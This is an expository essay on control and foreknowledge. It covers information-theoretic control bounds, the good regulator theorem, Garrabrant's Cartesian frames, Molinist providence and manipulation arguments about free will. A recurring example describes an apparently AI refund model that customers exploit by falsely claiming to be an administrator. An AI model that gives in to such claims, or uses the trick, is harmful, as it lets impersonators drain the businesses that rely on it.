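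Each bit of information gathered adds at most one bit of control beyond the open-loop maximum, which is the most entropy that can be removed without measurement from any possible starting distribution, not just the actual one. People often leave out this qualification about starting distributions, which Touchette and Lloyd specify in a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. For example, a dial that is equally likely to be in any of four positions has an entropy of two bits. One button sends positions 1 and 2 to position 1 and leaves the others alone. A second button sends 3 and 4 to position 1, but moves 1 to 3 and 2 to 4. Pressed blindly, either button lowers the entropy by only half a bit. A person who knows which half of the dial the pointer is in can bring it to position 1 every time, removing both bits, so one bit of information has let her remove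 one and a half bits more than she could blindly. The bound still holds because the open-loop maximum is one bit, which the first button removes when the pointer is equally likely to be at 1 or 2.

How much the lamp's owner needs to know depends on its switch. If the button only ever turns the lamp off, she can press it without knowing whether the lamp is on. If there is no button, she can't change the lamp however well she sees it. Touchette and Lloyd distinguish between lowering the entropy of a system for someone who has seen a measurement and lowering it for everyone. A spectator who looks at the lamp removes her own uncertainty about its state, but someone who hasn't looked remains as uncertain as before unless somebody acts on the lamp.

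In some systems, every available action makes the state harder to predict. Touchette and Lloyd consider the logistic map, a standard example of chaos, in which a number x between 0 and 1 is repeatedly replaced by rx(1 − x). The controller can only make small changes to r. For suitable values of r, a small spread of starting points grows on average by a factor of 2^λ at each step, so a controller that never measures x only disturbs it. To hold x in place, the controller must measure at least as many bits per step as the smallest λ that any allowed r gives. It has the complete rule for what x will do next from the beginning, but it also needs to know where x is now.

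Touchette and Lloyd call the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite for control, but they acknowledge that low entropy is not the same as control. A lamp that is stuck on has zero entropy, even when someone wants it off. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to more general, convex cost functions, so it can use measures of success other than entropy.

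### Regulators and their models

A regulator can also fail by having too few responses. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, called this the law of requisite variety. Suppose six kinds of disturbance can affect a system, its regulator has three responses, and no single response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. Each outcome can then occur at most three times, once per response, so the six disturbances must produce at least two outcomes. With m disturbances and n responses, there must be at least m/n outcomes. A regulator who has only one response will get six different outcomes across the six disturbances, even when they know exactly which disturbance is coming.

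A later theorem seems to give knowledge a larger role. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, argued that regulating a system well requires making a model of it. People usually take this to mean that every good regulator contains a model of the system. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), for instance, describes the theorem this way and gives a thermostat as an example of such a regulator. If a model is something like a response table, then controlling an agent well would require conditional foreknowledge.

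The proof supports a much weaker claim, that the simplest optimal regulator assigns one response to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby define successful regulation as making the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. The regulator responds to each state, perhaps at random, and the state and response together determine the outcome. Suppose that in one state, an optimal regulator sometimes gave a response leading to outcome 1 and sometimes another leading to outcome 2. It could lower the entropy by shifting some probability from one response to the other, in whichever direction made the probabilities of the two outcomes more unequal, so it wasn't optimal after all. All the responses it ever gives in a particular state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it could use just one of them without raising the entropy.

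This assignment is the "model". It lists what the regulator does in each state, and it needn't include what the system would do if someone treated it differently. It could even be constant, with the regulator doing the same thing in every state. Conant and Ashby note that the theorem allows for regulators that are just as successful without being models, though these are unnecessarily complex. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) criticizes the word "every" in the 1970 paper's title for the same reason. It proves a different theorem, with a different notion of a model, that does cover every good regulator, though the model may be trivial. *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* also calls some of the 1970 paper's claims misleading.

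### Controlling what nobody predicted

A thermostat might turn the heating on when a room falls below 19 degrees and off when it rises above 21. If someone leaves a window open, thirty guests arrive or a cold front comes through a day early, it still switches the heating correctly, without a forecast or any information about the cause. A meteorologist who had predicted the cold front to the minute but had no heating could not keep the room warm.

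Whoever wired up the thermostat had to know that heating warms the room, because a thermostat wired the other way round would let a cold room get colder. But that knowledge is a tiny part of a complete account of how the room would respond to everything that could happen to it. The thermostat also needs the right equipment. If it controls only a boiler, it can't cool the room during a heat wave, however accurate its reading.

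Conant and Ashby call regulation error-controlled when the regulator acts only after something has started to go wrong. They illustrate its weakness with a cow. A center in the cow's brain responds to a drop in blood temperature by generating more heat, but the blood has to cool first. But if someone puts a sensitive thermometer in the brain and blows ice-cold air over the cow, the temperature rises without dropping first, because nerves in the skin sense the cold air and the body responds before the blood cools. In principle, a regulator that responds to the causes of errors can be perfect, whereas one that responds to the errors themselves always leaves some variation.

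The shop could control its losses the way a thermostat controls temperature, by automatically stopping all refunds once the day's total reached $500. This would work even if nobody knew that a claim to be an administrator triggers refunds, or that customers had started making such claims. But the shop would lose $500 before the cap took effect. A manager who knew the response table could block messages that made the claim before the shop lost anything. Her knowledge would improve the control that the shop could have without it.

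### Knowing a fact and controlling it

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, found a case where having knowledge rules out having control, and vice versa, although this report has so far treated them as things a person might have in any combination. His approach defines knowing a fact as having policies that depend on it.

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) gives the example of a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella. She has only the first two options below if she doesn't know the weather, and all four if she does.

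| Option | If it rains | If it is sunny |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry it | Umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |
| Never carry it | No umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |
| Carry it only in rain | Umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |
| Carry it only in sun | No umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |

Every world in the last two rows already appears in the first two, so knowing the weather doesn't change the image (the list of things that could happen). But it does let her choose the third option, which guarantees that she has an umbrella exactly when she needs one. Neither of the first two options guarantees this, so knowledge has given her more control over whether she is suitably equipped.

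Under Garrabrant's definitions, an agent can observe whether a fact S holds if, for any two of its options a₀ and a₁, it has an option that gives the same result as a₀ wherever S comes out true and as a₁ wherever S comes out false. It can control S if one of its options makes S true in every possible environment and another makes S false in every possible environment. Garrabrant proved that no fact is both observable and controllable if there is at least one possible environment.

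The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an agent can observe S, and that in some environment option a₀ would make S true and option a₁ would make it false. Then the agent must also have an option that copies a₁ if S is true and a₀ if S is false. If S is true under this option, the agent has copied a₁, so S is false. If S is false, the agent has copied a₀, so S is true. Both cases are contradictory, so in any given environment, an observable fact must be the same whichever option the agent takes. The agent therefore can't control the fact, because control would require options that make it true and options that make it false.

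A companion result covers facts that an agent can make true but may not be able to make false. An agent can both observe and guarantee such a fact if and only if the agent has at least one option and the fact holds in every world in the image. The fact is then inevitable, whatever the agent does.

A thermostat measures the temperature at nine o'clock and affects the temperature a few minutes later. These are different facts, so the thermostat is not a counterexample. Its action at nine could not depend on the later temperature, because that temperature would be determined by the action itself.

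The same distinction applies to the refund model. A customer can know that the model would refund anyone who claimed to be an administrator, and can make his message depend on this. He can still control whether the model issues the refund, because he knows what the table contains and his message determines which row applies. But he couldn't base his message on the model's eventual reply while still being free to get either reply. On Garrabrant's definitions, conditional foreknowledge of an action is compatible with controlling it, but unconditional foreknowledge that one can act on is not.

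The definitions have some odd consequences. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes a powerless bystander who counts as able to observe everything because he has only one option, and choosing between an option and itself requires no information. The definition of control is very demanding. If one possible environment is that a meteor strikes before the umbrella's owner is born, she no longer controls whether she carries it, because no option guarantees it in every environment. It seems best to treat Garrabrant's theorem as a result about which choices can depend on which facts, not as a complete account of what people mean by knowing and controlling.

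### Intelligence about an opponent's moves

*Intelligence in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Yuan, 2019) presents a formal logic for what a side gains by learning what its opponent will do. Its main example is the Battle of the Atlantic in the Second World War. In the example, Allied admirals choose routes for their convoys and German commanders choose routes for their submarines. The Germans win if the convoys and submarines meet, and otherwise the Allies win.

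If neither side knows the other's choice, neither has a strategy that is certain to win. But for much of 1941 to 1943, one side or the other was reading its opponent's messages. Naumov and Yuan write [C]ᵢφ to mean that a group C has a strategy for achieving φ as long as it knows what the members of another group I will do. Without intelligence, the British would need a single route that was safe whatever the Germans did, but with it they need only a safe route for each thing the Germans might do. Intelligence gives them no new routes, but it lets them guarantee that the convoy gets through.

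Even perfect intelligence about the opponent may not be enough. In a second version, Russian mines block one of three routes, and neither the British nor the Germans know which. Suppose the mines are on route 1 and the British learn that the submarine will take route 2. Route 3 is safe, so the British have a winning choice, and they know they have one. But they don't know which route it is, because for all they can tell, the mines are on route 3 and route 1 is safe. Naumov and Yuan don't count this as having a strategy, because they require a group to know what its strategy is. The British and the Russians together do have one, because the Russians know where the mines are.

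One axiom of the logic, Intelligence Monotonicity, states that learning the moves of more people never takes away a strategy. But Everitt and colleagues note that more information can leave an agent worse off when others are involved, because an adversary who knows about it may behave more cautiously. The two claims are compatible. Naumov and Yuan ask what a group can guarantee against every move its opponents might make, so it doesn't matter if the opponents change their minds. Everitt and colleagues consider the agent's expected payoff, which depends on what the adversary actually does. In the Atlantic, for example, the Allies changed their convoy code as soon as they realized the Germans were reading it, and the Germans never broke the new one.

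Another axiom, None to Analyze, concerns a group with no members. If such a group can achieve an outcome with intelligence about other people's moves, it can achieve the same outcome without it. The group has nobody to act on the intelligence, so the outcome would have happened anyway. The spectator who can only watch the refund model has a great deal of intelligence, but no more power over the refunds than the empty group.

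## Choosing the circumstances of agents whose choices are foreknown

Molinism, named after Luis de Molina, is a theory of providence, meaning God's government of the world. In this theory, God uses his middle knowledge to choose which creatures and circumstances there will be. Molinists want providence to cover everything that happens, including what people freely do, but also hold that nothing can causally determine a free action. If God caused Peter to tell the truth, Peter would not be telling it freely. Molina's solution was that God finds a circumstance in which Peter would freely tell the truth and puts him in it.

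### Three stages of knowledge

Molinists divide God's knowledge into three stages:

- Natural knowledge covers necessary truths, such as those of arithmetic, and everything that is possible.
- Middle knowledge covers what each possible creature would freely do in each circumstance.
- Free knowledge covers what actually exists and happens.

The stages follow an order of explanation, not of time. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, God has to grasp what the numbers and signs mean to know that 1 + 1 = 2, but there was never a time when he didn't know it.

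God's decision about what to create comes after his middle knowledge and before his free knowledge. His natural knowledge covers which circumstances could arise and what each creature could do in them. Middle knowledge adds the response table of every creature he might make. Once he decides whom to create and what circumstances they will face, he knows the whole future from the tables and his own decision.

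The encyclopedia article uses its own author, John Laing, as an example. Suppose Laing would freely write an article on middle knowledge if given the opportunity. God knows this before deciding whether to create Laing. If God wants the article, he can create Laing and arrange for an editor to invite him, and Laing will freely write it.

God doesn't decide what the tables contain, and Adams explains why Molinists can't say he does. If God made it true that Laing would accept if invited, God would be causing the acceptance to follow from the invitation, and Laing would not seem to be free. Nor can the conditional be a necessary truth, because then the invitation would necessitate the acceptance. It must therefore be a truth that could have been false and that God did not decide. In *Modest Molinism*, Bergmann (2024) compares all such conditionals to a hand of cards that God was dealt "by no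 one in particular".

In this respect, God has less power than the refund model's developers, who can change its response table by retraining it. He can choose which creatures will exist and which rows of their tables will apply, but he can't change the entries.

### Full control over less than everything

Bergmann says that the God of Molinism has "full providential control" over free actions, and defines this in two parts. If a creature would freely perform an action in some circumstance it could be in, God can bring it about that the action occurs. God also ensures that no other free actions ever occur. The definition does not require that God can obtain every free action a creature could perform.

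Suppose God wants Maria to freely return a lost wallet, and she could find it in only three circumstances. The table shows two sets of conditionals that might have been true of her.

| How Maria finds the wallet | Favorable set | Unfavorable set |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| With a friend watching | Returns it | Keeps it |
| With a photo of the owner's children inside | Returns it | Keeps it |

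If the favorable set is true, God can get Maria to return the wallet by making sure that a friend is watching. If the unfavorable set is true, Maria will keep the wallet whichever of the three circumstances he brings about, although she is free and so able to return it. On Bergmann's definition, God still has full control, because there is no circumstance in which she would return it.

The customer with the tone menu couldn't get a refund because he lacked access to one of the conditions, whereas God has access to every condition and still cannot bring about the act he wants.

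Molinists express this limit by distinguishing two ways of making something happen. God strongly actualizes an event if he causes it, and weakly actualizes it if he places a free creature in circumstances where the creature will freely cause it. Under the unfavorable set, God could strongly actualize the wallet's return by moving Maria's arm, but then she wouldn't be returning it freely. Nor can he weakly actualize her returning it. So although a world in which she freely returns the wallet is possible, God can't create it. Rubio (2024), in *Still Another Anti-Molinist Argument*, follows the philosopher Alvin Plantinga in calling the worlds God can create "feasible".

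Plantinga suggested that God could be unlucky enough that even creating someone more honest than Maria wouldn't solve the problem. Perhaps every possible free person would do something wrong at some point, whatever world God put them in, a condition Plantinga called transworld depravity. If so, God couldn't create people who were free to make moral choices and never made a bad one, which would help to explain how a good and omnipotent God could exist alongside evil. Adams reports that Francisco Suárez, an earlier defender of middle knowledge, thought God could obtain just about any free act he wanted from a creature and found the alternative "incredible".

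Bergmann doubts that Plantinga has shown such bad luck to be possible. Even if we have no reason to think that a particular combination of conditionals is impossible, it doesn't follow that we can see that it is possible. *A counterexample to Plantinga's Free Will Defense* goes further and argues that there are two morally perfect worlds such that God could always create at least one of them.

Rubio worries that the conditionals could leave God with hardly any choice. Suppose three conditionals are true:

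- If Ann were invited to the party, Ben would sing.
- If Ann were not invited, Carl would come.
- If Carl came, Ben would sing.

Ann is either invited or not, so Ben sings either way. God cannot prevent this, even by creating nobody, because then Ann would not be invited. Molinists can reply that the second conditional is false, because whether Carl would come depends on much more than Ann's invitation, including whether Carl exists. Rubio acknowledges that they may want to reject conditionals whose conditions specify so little. He also says that the simplest version of his argument shows only that Molinists shouldn't accept both of its assumptions. One is that for every agent, circumstance and action, the agent either would perform the action there or would not. The other is a standard logic for conditionals.

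But Rubio's worry also applies in less extreme cases. If Smith would have a conversation with Jones whenever God created Smith, God couldn't create Smith without Jones. Even an infinite number of feasible worlds might give God little control if they differed only in the number of stars. Bergmann's definition doesn't address this, since it doesn't specify how many different histories God must be able to choose among. A God who could obtain everything that any creature would do but had only one history to choose would be in much the same position as the astronomer with her eclipse.

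Some rows of the tables might also have no definite entry. Bergmann gives the example of a match that would light if struck in some ways but not in others, so it is false that it would light if struck and also false that it would not. Specifying how someone strikes the match usually fixes this. But Bergmann suggests that for some free choices, even the most detailed description of the circumstances might leave open what the person would do. God could still have full control by keeping creatures out of these circumstances, or he might knowingly take a risk. If every row were like this, he would have no such control over free actions.

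### Knowing only what will happen

Many Christians believe that God has only simple foreknowledge, which covers the whole future, including everyone's free actions. *More on Molinism* (Fischer, 2009) points out that such foreknowledge seems to leave God with little power to govern, because people's future free actions are in a sense "given to Him".

Hasker (2009), in *Why Simple Foreknowledge Is Still Useless*, argues that such knowledge would come too late to guide anything God does. People often suppose that God foresaw that King Saul would be unfit to rule, and so arranged for David to defeat Goliath and become a famous candidate for the throne. But if God sees the whole future at once, he also sees David's victory and his own part in it. Hasker's argument goes like this:

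1. If God bases a decision on his foreknowledge, the decision must come after the foreknowledge in the order of explanation.
2. If God's foreknowledge includes a decision, the decision must come before the foreknowledge in that order.
3. So God can't base a decision on foreknowledge that includes it.

Complete foreknowledge includes all of God's decisions, so he can't base any of them on it.

Hunt replied with a parallel argument in the same issue of the journal (*Contra Hasker*, 2009). To be someone's father, John must be born before that person, and to be someone's son, he must be born after that person. It doesn't follow that no son can be a father, because "that person" refers to two different people. Hunt says Hasker makes the same mistake with "that foreknowledge".

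His counterexample is a game of rock-paper-scissors between God and Satan. God secretly chooses first, Satan then chooses freely, and God reveals his own choice. If God could only guess what Satan would do, he might lose, but with simple foreknowledge he always wins, because he can base his choice of rock on knowing that Satan will choose scissors. God also knows that he will choose rock, but he bases nothing on that knowledge.

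Hasker finds this unintelligible because if God already knows that he will arrange David's victory, and why, he has nothing left to decide. Hunt holds that knowing one's own future decision is irrelevant to making it, just as knowing that his house keys are in his left pocket is irrelevant to deciding whether to spend a few days in Prague. *Divine providence, simple foreknowledge, and the 'Metaphysical Principle'* objects that Hunt's position (2004) still allows circular chains of causes. According to *Simple Foreknowledge is Useless for Providence*, Hasker has also asked how God would know which parts of the future to consult and which to keep from himself until he had decided.

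Hunt's example seems to refute the claim that simple foreknowledge could never help God. But the game is set up so that God's choice can't affect Satan's. God gains the chance to prepare for Satan's choice, as the outside firm did when it learned which refund request was coming. He can beat scissors, but knowing that Satan will choose scissors gives him no way to get Satan to choose paper. For that, he would need to know what Satan would do if something were different. Hasker reports that Hunt agrees that Molinism would give God more control than simple foreknowledge.

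The problem is harder when God's action could affect what he foresees. In the Gospels, Jesus tells Peter that Peter will deny him, and Peter does. Being told may have changed Peter's state of mind, so God's decision to tell him seems to depend on a denial that depends partly on the telling. According to Hasker, Alexander Pruss suggests that Peter had temporarily forgotten the warning when the time came, so he would have denied Jesus whether or not he had been told. God could use this fact to decide whether to tell him.

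Hasker replies that a forgotten warning could still have affected Peter's brain, and that God's knowledge of the denial would include the warning's effects, so the circle remains. Even if Pruss is right, he has solved the problem by giving God some conditional knowledge. God now uses two rows of Peter's response table that happen to have the same entry, rather than just the prediction that Peter will deny Jesus.

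Molinism may have a similar problem. *Counterfactuals of Divine Freedom* argues that, for Molinists, truths about what God would do can't depend on his will either. God would then know his decision before making it, and so couldn't rationally deliberate about which world to create. Rubio, like Molina, thinks God chooses these truths when he chooses a world. If that is right, Molinism avoids the problem, because God's middle knowledge covers only what creatures would do.

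### Whether so much control leaves anyone free

Other critics think Molinism gives God too much control. According to Bergmann, Hasker and Nick Trakakis have objected that a God who places people in circumstances knowing what they will do is manipulating them, and that people he manipulates aren't free. In a 2009 paper, Dean Zimmerman turned this into a more ambitious argument:

1. The conditionals about free creatures could have been different, and no other facts settle which of them are true.
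2. Any consistent combination of them is therefore possible.
3. Under some combinations, God could get every possible creature to do anything it was able to do, just by changing details that seem irrelevant to its choices.
4. If Molinism is true, creatures could be free even under those combinations.
5. But no creature so completely under someone else's control could be free.
6. So Molinism is false.

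Zimmerman's favorite example of an irrelevant detail is the pattern of dust specks before the Big Bang. Suppose when Maria finds the wallet, she would return it if the dust had been in one pattern and keep it if the dust had been in another. God could then decide what she does by arranging the dust billions of years before she was born.

Bergmann thinks this argument mixes two objections. The first, which he calls the Irrelevance Objection, is that old dust couldn't believably make a difference to Maria's choice. The second, the Extreme Manipulation Objection, is that nobody could be free if God could control every possible action of every possible creature, however he exercised that control. Someone who dismissed the dust example could still raise the second objection, because God might have the same control through people's moods and the remarks they overhear.

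To deal with the dust, Bergmann proposes a rule that God can't control a choice by changing things irrelevant to it. A circumstance is irrelevant if it is not part of the person's mental states and has no effect on them. Zimmerman thinks Molinists can't accept such a rule, because they deny that facts of this kind make the conditionals true. Bergmann replies that what makes a circumstance relevant to a choice needn't be what makes a conditional about the choice true. His reply shows that a Molinist can accept the rule without contradiction, but it doesn't explain why the rule would hold. If nothing settles which conditionals are true, it is hard to see what would prevent the choices they describe from varying with the dust.

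Bergmann also questions the second step, because nobody has shown that the conditionals could come in every combination. He questions Plantinga's defense for the same reason, and notes that Craig (2011), in *Yet Another Failed Anti-Molinist Argument*, makes this point against Zimmerman too. Bergmann admits that the objection doesn't achieve very much, because he can't rule out the troublesome combinations either. It is also a problem for Molinists who like Plantinga's explanation of evil, which needs some very unlucky combinations to be possible.

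The fifth step is the most important, and Zimmerman admits he does not know how to prove it. The Molinist Thomas Flint replied that Zimmerman's stories about controlled people give undecided readers no reason to accept the step. Bergmann agrees, and adds Flint's point that creatures have a power over the conditionals that God lacks. If Maria freely returns the wallet, she could have kept it, and if she had, it would have been false that she would return it in those circumstances.

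Bergmann also argues that control over every possible action threatens freedom no more than control over the actions people actually perform, a kind of control all Molinists accept. In Luke's Gospel, Jesus seems to know that a man will give up his donkey if the disciples say, "The Lord has need of it". Zimmerman agrees that if this man is free, so are the creatures in Zimmerman's extreme cases, but he concludes that none of them is free, whereas Bergmann concludes that they all are. The comparison therefore doesn't favor either side. It shows only that someone who accepts Molinist control in ordinary cases can't object to the extreme cases just because they involve more control.

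Bergmann thinks the word "manipulation" makes God's control sound worse than it is, because people associate it with bad motives. He compares God to a parent who arranges things for a child's good, and points out that even a God without middle knowledge would know people well enough to influence them greatly. Even if this shows that the control is kind, it doesn't answer Zimmerman's main complaint, because a person under kind control could still be unfree. *On Molinism and Manipulation* also rejects the kinder picture and concludes that Molinist providence is objectionable manipulation and incompatible with libertarian freedom.

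Zimmerman and Bergmann both accept that, given suitable conditionals about what people would freely do, God would control what they do, but they disagree about whether people could then control it too. Black, the neurosurgeon, needed a machine in case Jones leaned toward Carter. The God of Molinism needs no such machine, because he can avoid circumstances in which people would freely do what he doesn't want, provided there are alternatives. No one overrides people's reasoning, but God has chosen the circumstances in which they reason.

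Fischer distinguishes this dispute from an older puzzle about foreknowledge. Suppose God believed yesterday that Maria would return the wallet today, and God can't be wrong. Maria could keep it only if God had believed something different, but she can't change what God believed yesterday. This argument would apply even if God had no influence on Maria's circumstances. Molinists need an answer to it, such as that God's past beliefs aren't fixed in the way other past events are. Fischer points out that middle knowledge explains how God could govern but doesn't provide this answer, because it presupposes that God can know about free actions in advance.

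### If nothing makes the conditionals true

The discussion so far has assumed that the tables have entries for God to know. Adams doubts this because it is hard to see what would make such conditionals true. A prediction about Maria can be true because it matches what she later does. If she never finds a wallet, though, "Maria would return a wallet if she found one" has nothing to match. Conditionals are often true because one thing causes another or logically guarantees it, as when a glass would break if someone dropped it. But if finding the wallet guaranteed that Maria would return it, she wouldn't be returning it freely. Philosophers call this the grounding objection.

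A related objection uses the philosopher David Lewis's example of the composers Verdi and Bizet. If they had been compatriots, Bizet might have been Italian or Verdi might have been French, and neither answer seems better. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Molinists reply that a free choice is different because only one thing can vary. If John asks Stefana to marry him, she either accepts or she doesn't. This removes one source of uncertainty, but it leaves unexplained what would make it true, if John never asks, that she would have accepted.

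Trenton Merricks gives an answer that Bergmann finds plausible. A conditional such as "if Maria found a wallet, she would freely return it" is true because, if she found one, she would freely return it. In that sense its truth depends on the world, even though no actual fact about Maria or her surroundings guarantees it. Merricks and Bergmann think it is a mistake to expect such a fact, though people who do expect one will feel that this answer only repeats the conditional.

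Adams also has an argument that doesn't depend on finding a ground. It uses the order of explanation again:

1. For Molinists, the truth of the conditionals about Maria comes before God's decision to create her.
2. That decision comes before her existence, which comes before everything she does.
3. So the truth that she would return the wallet comes before her returning it.
4. That truth rules out her keeping the wallet in those circumstances.
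5. If an action is free, nothing that comes before the person's choosing and acting can rule out the alternative.
6. So Maria doesn't return the wallet freely.

Adams considers the fifth step the most debatable, and he expects Molinists to reject it. Like Flint, they can say that Maria has the power to make the conditional false by keeping the wallet. But then her choice today helps to explain a truth that God used in deciding whether to create her. Adams finds this explanatory loop implausible, though he doesn't claim to have proved it impossible.

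If the grounding objection succeeds, God lacks the knowledge he needs for Molinist control, but he can still arrange circumstances. He could put a friend beside Maria when she found the wallet, but he couldn't know that this would get the wallet returned, because there would be no truth about whether it would. Adams allows that conditionals about actual creatures might become true once the creatures have acted, but that would be too late for God to use them in deciding what to create. Hasker says simple foreknowledge also comes too late.

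God might still know how likely Maria was to return the wallet in each circumstance. Suppose God's plan requires ten independent free actions, each with a probability of 0.9 in the best circumstance. The chance that they all happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If the plan requires a hundred, the chance is about one in 38,000. If God could respond after each disappointment, he would do much better, but he couldn't guarantee any particular free action in advance. Open theists, who believe that God knows future free actions only as probabilities, accept this loss of control.

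### Knowledge and circumstances without the theology

People use the same method on each other with far less than a complete table of what the other person would do. If a father knows that his daughter will do her homework before supper but not afterward, he can get her to do it by serving supper late. He can do this without changing what she is like or supervising her.

If there are true conditionals of this kind, a person who knows them in time can control what an agent does by choosing its circumstances, provided the agent would act differently in different circumstances. But even God, who knows every row of the table and can bring about any circumstance, can't get Maria to return the wallet if the unfavorable set of conditionals is true of her. Neither more knowledge nor more power over circumstances would help him. He would have to be able to make her a different sort of person, which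 a maker who could write the table's entries might do.

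## Making an agent with foreknowledge of what it will do

The philosopher Alfred Mele imagined a maker of this kind in *Free Will and Luck* (2006). Diana is a goddess in a deterministic universe, where the laws of nature and the state of everything at one moment fix everything that happens afterward. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She calculates that if she assembles atoms in a particular way to make a zygote, or fertilized egg, inside a woman called Mary, it will grow into a man who brings the event about, so she makes it. Thirty years later the man, Ernie, thinks about what to do, decides that a certain act would be best, and performs it.

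Mele doesn't specify the act, but suppose Ernie burns down a barn. Nobody has threatened or hypnotized him. He is mentally healthy, reasons reliably and has excellent self-control.

The God of Molinism chooses the circumstances for creatures whose response tables are already fixed, whereas Diana foresees Ernie's circumstances and chooses his table by choosing which zygote to make. If c\* is everything Ernie will meet in his life up to that day, she picks a zygote whose table f gives "burns the barn" for f(c\*).

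Mele used the story in what philosophers call the zygote argument. Schlosser (2015), in *Manipulation and the zygote argument*, states it roughly like this:

1. Ernie is not a free agent and is not morally responsible for anything.
2. Diana made Ernie's zygote, while others form naturally, but in a deterministic universe this makes no significant difference to whether the people they grow into are free and responsible.
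3. So nobody in a deterministic universe is free or responsible.

Because the conclusion is so general, Mele asks us to suppose that Diana planned everything Ernie ever does, not just the fire.

Compatibilists must reject one of the premises, because they think people can be free and responsible in a deterministic universe. Mele sees no way to reject the second. If an identical zygote had formed naturally, and the man it became had gone through the same reasoning and burned the same barn, he would have had no more say in how his zygote formed than Ernie had. It is hard to see why the origin of a fertilized egg should affect whether an adult is to blame for a fire thirty years later.

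### Whether Ernie is responsible and whether Diana controls him

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, to judge someone responsible is, roughly, to attribute certain powers and capacities to that person and to see the behavior as a result of using them. Ernie's responsibility therefore depends on his own powers, whereas Diana's control over him depends on hers.

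She seems to control Ernie, at least at the start. Before she makes the zygote, she can choose one that will lead to the fire or one that won't, and she will reliably get the outcome she chooses. But someone could accept this and still blame Ernie, just as we can blame both an arsonist and the person who hired him. Someone could also think a man isn't responsible for what he does without thinking that anyone controls him, as incompatibilists do about Ernie's naturally conceived double.

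Derk Pereboom's four cases, from *Living without Free Will* (2001), help separate the two questions. In each case, a man called Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons. He can usually regulate his behavior by moral reasons, and he doesn't act on an irresistible desire. The cases differ in what leads him to reason selfishly. The last column of this table is not part of Pereboom's argument.

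| Case | Why Plum reasons as he does | Who else controls his decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists act on his brain when he decides | The neuroscientists, until he decides |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life | The neuroscientists, but only at the beginning |
| 3 | His family and community trained him strictly when he was too young to resist | His trainers, as far as they can predict the results |
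| 4 | Ordinary causes in a deterministic universe | Nobody |

Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible. For instance, it seems irrelevant whether the programming happened a few seconds or forty years before the killing. If he is right, Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either, and neither is anyone else whose actions have deterministic causes beyond their control.

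A compatibilist can reason in the other direction, from the judgment that the ordinary Plum of Case 4 is responsible to the conclusion that he is responsible in the other cases too. The philosopher Michael McKenna calls this a hard-line reply. In a soft-line reply, the compatibilist accepts that a manipulated person is not responsible and looks for a difference between that person and an ordinary one.

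Other people's control over Plum goes from continuous in Case 1 to nonexistent in Case 4, while Pereboom's verdict on Plum's responsibility stays the same. So Pereboom can't rely on the idea that Plum is not responsible because someone else controls him. A reader who finds that idea convincing has a reason to treat Case 4 differently from the rest.

### Fischer's reply and Schlosser's

Fischer thinks Ernie is responsible, though he doesn't think everyone in such stories is. In another of Mele's cases, Ann is a philosopher who enjoys working very long hours, while her colleague Beth has many other interests. The dean can't persuade Beth to work harder, so he has scientists secretly give her Ann's values. Beth now works as hard as Ann and fully endorses her new life. The case shows why Mele thinks an agent's history is important to responsibility, since Beth now has the same psychology as Ann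 but didn't acquire it in the normal way.

Fischer agrees that this sort of manipulation can remove responsibility, because people are responsible only for decisions that come from a mechanism of their own. But Gudmunsen (2023) reports in *Artificial Moral Agency* that Fischer does not extend this to Ernie or to the Plum of Case 2. The mechanism that developed from Diana's zygote is the only one Ernie has ever had, so Fischer counts it as his own. Frankfurt took the more extreme view that people's histories don't matter in themselves, so even a manipulator could create a morally free agent.

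Fischer admits that his reply leaves compatibilists in an awkward position. He accepts the second premise, that Ernie's origin makes no significant difference. Many readers think Ernie is not responsible, so an opponent can say that ordinary people in a deterministic universe are just as worrying a case. Fischer calls the result a dialectical stalemate.

Schlosser tries to avoid the stalemate by rejecting the second premise instead. He finds it almost unbelievable that Diana could control thirty years of Ernie's life merely by arranging a zygote. Ernie will meet a vast number of situations, and each will change him a little. Diana's control would be easier to understand if she kept watching him and adjusting his surroundings. If she does nothing after the start, she must put the zygote into surroundings that will interact with it in the right way at every step, so that Ernie and his circumstances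 are "made for each other".

According to Schlosser, we miss this when we consider the making of the zygote separately from Ernie's later life. Ernie's naturally conceived double also has a table f and meets conditions c\*, and f(c\*) is also burning the barn, but nobody chose the double's f with c\* in mind. Schlosser calls what Diana does indirect manipulation and thinks it affects responsibility.

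Arranging someone's circumstances does not always have this effect. Schlosser's example is Eduard, who was conceived and grew up normally. Diana knows that Eduard would make and then break a promise in certain circumstances, and she arranges them. He seems no less responsible than if they had come about by chance, because he is already the kind of man who breaks promises. Schlosser calls such circumstances eliciting, because they only bring out a character someone already has. Formative circumstances, such as those of early childhood, shape people in ways they are not responsible for. Transformative circumstances lead people to remake themselves, and they are partly responsible for the result. Schlosser thinks Eduard would not be responsible if Diana arranged all his circumstances, of all three kinds, so that he would do certain things, and thinks the same of Ernie.

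Schlosser acknowledges that this last step rests on intuition, and not everyone will share it. Molinists hold that God chooses every circumstance of every life with full knowledge of the results, and that people are still free.

Schlosser also draws on Stephen Kearns's argument about failed manipulation. Suppose Diana succeeds in making Ernie a sensible adult, but he then starts doing things she neither planned nor foresaw, and the barn never burns. His universe is still deterministic. Someone with no settled view about determinism may well think this Ernie is responsible for what he does. That suggests the original Ernie seems unfree because Diana's manipulation succeeds, not because his universe is deterministic.

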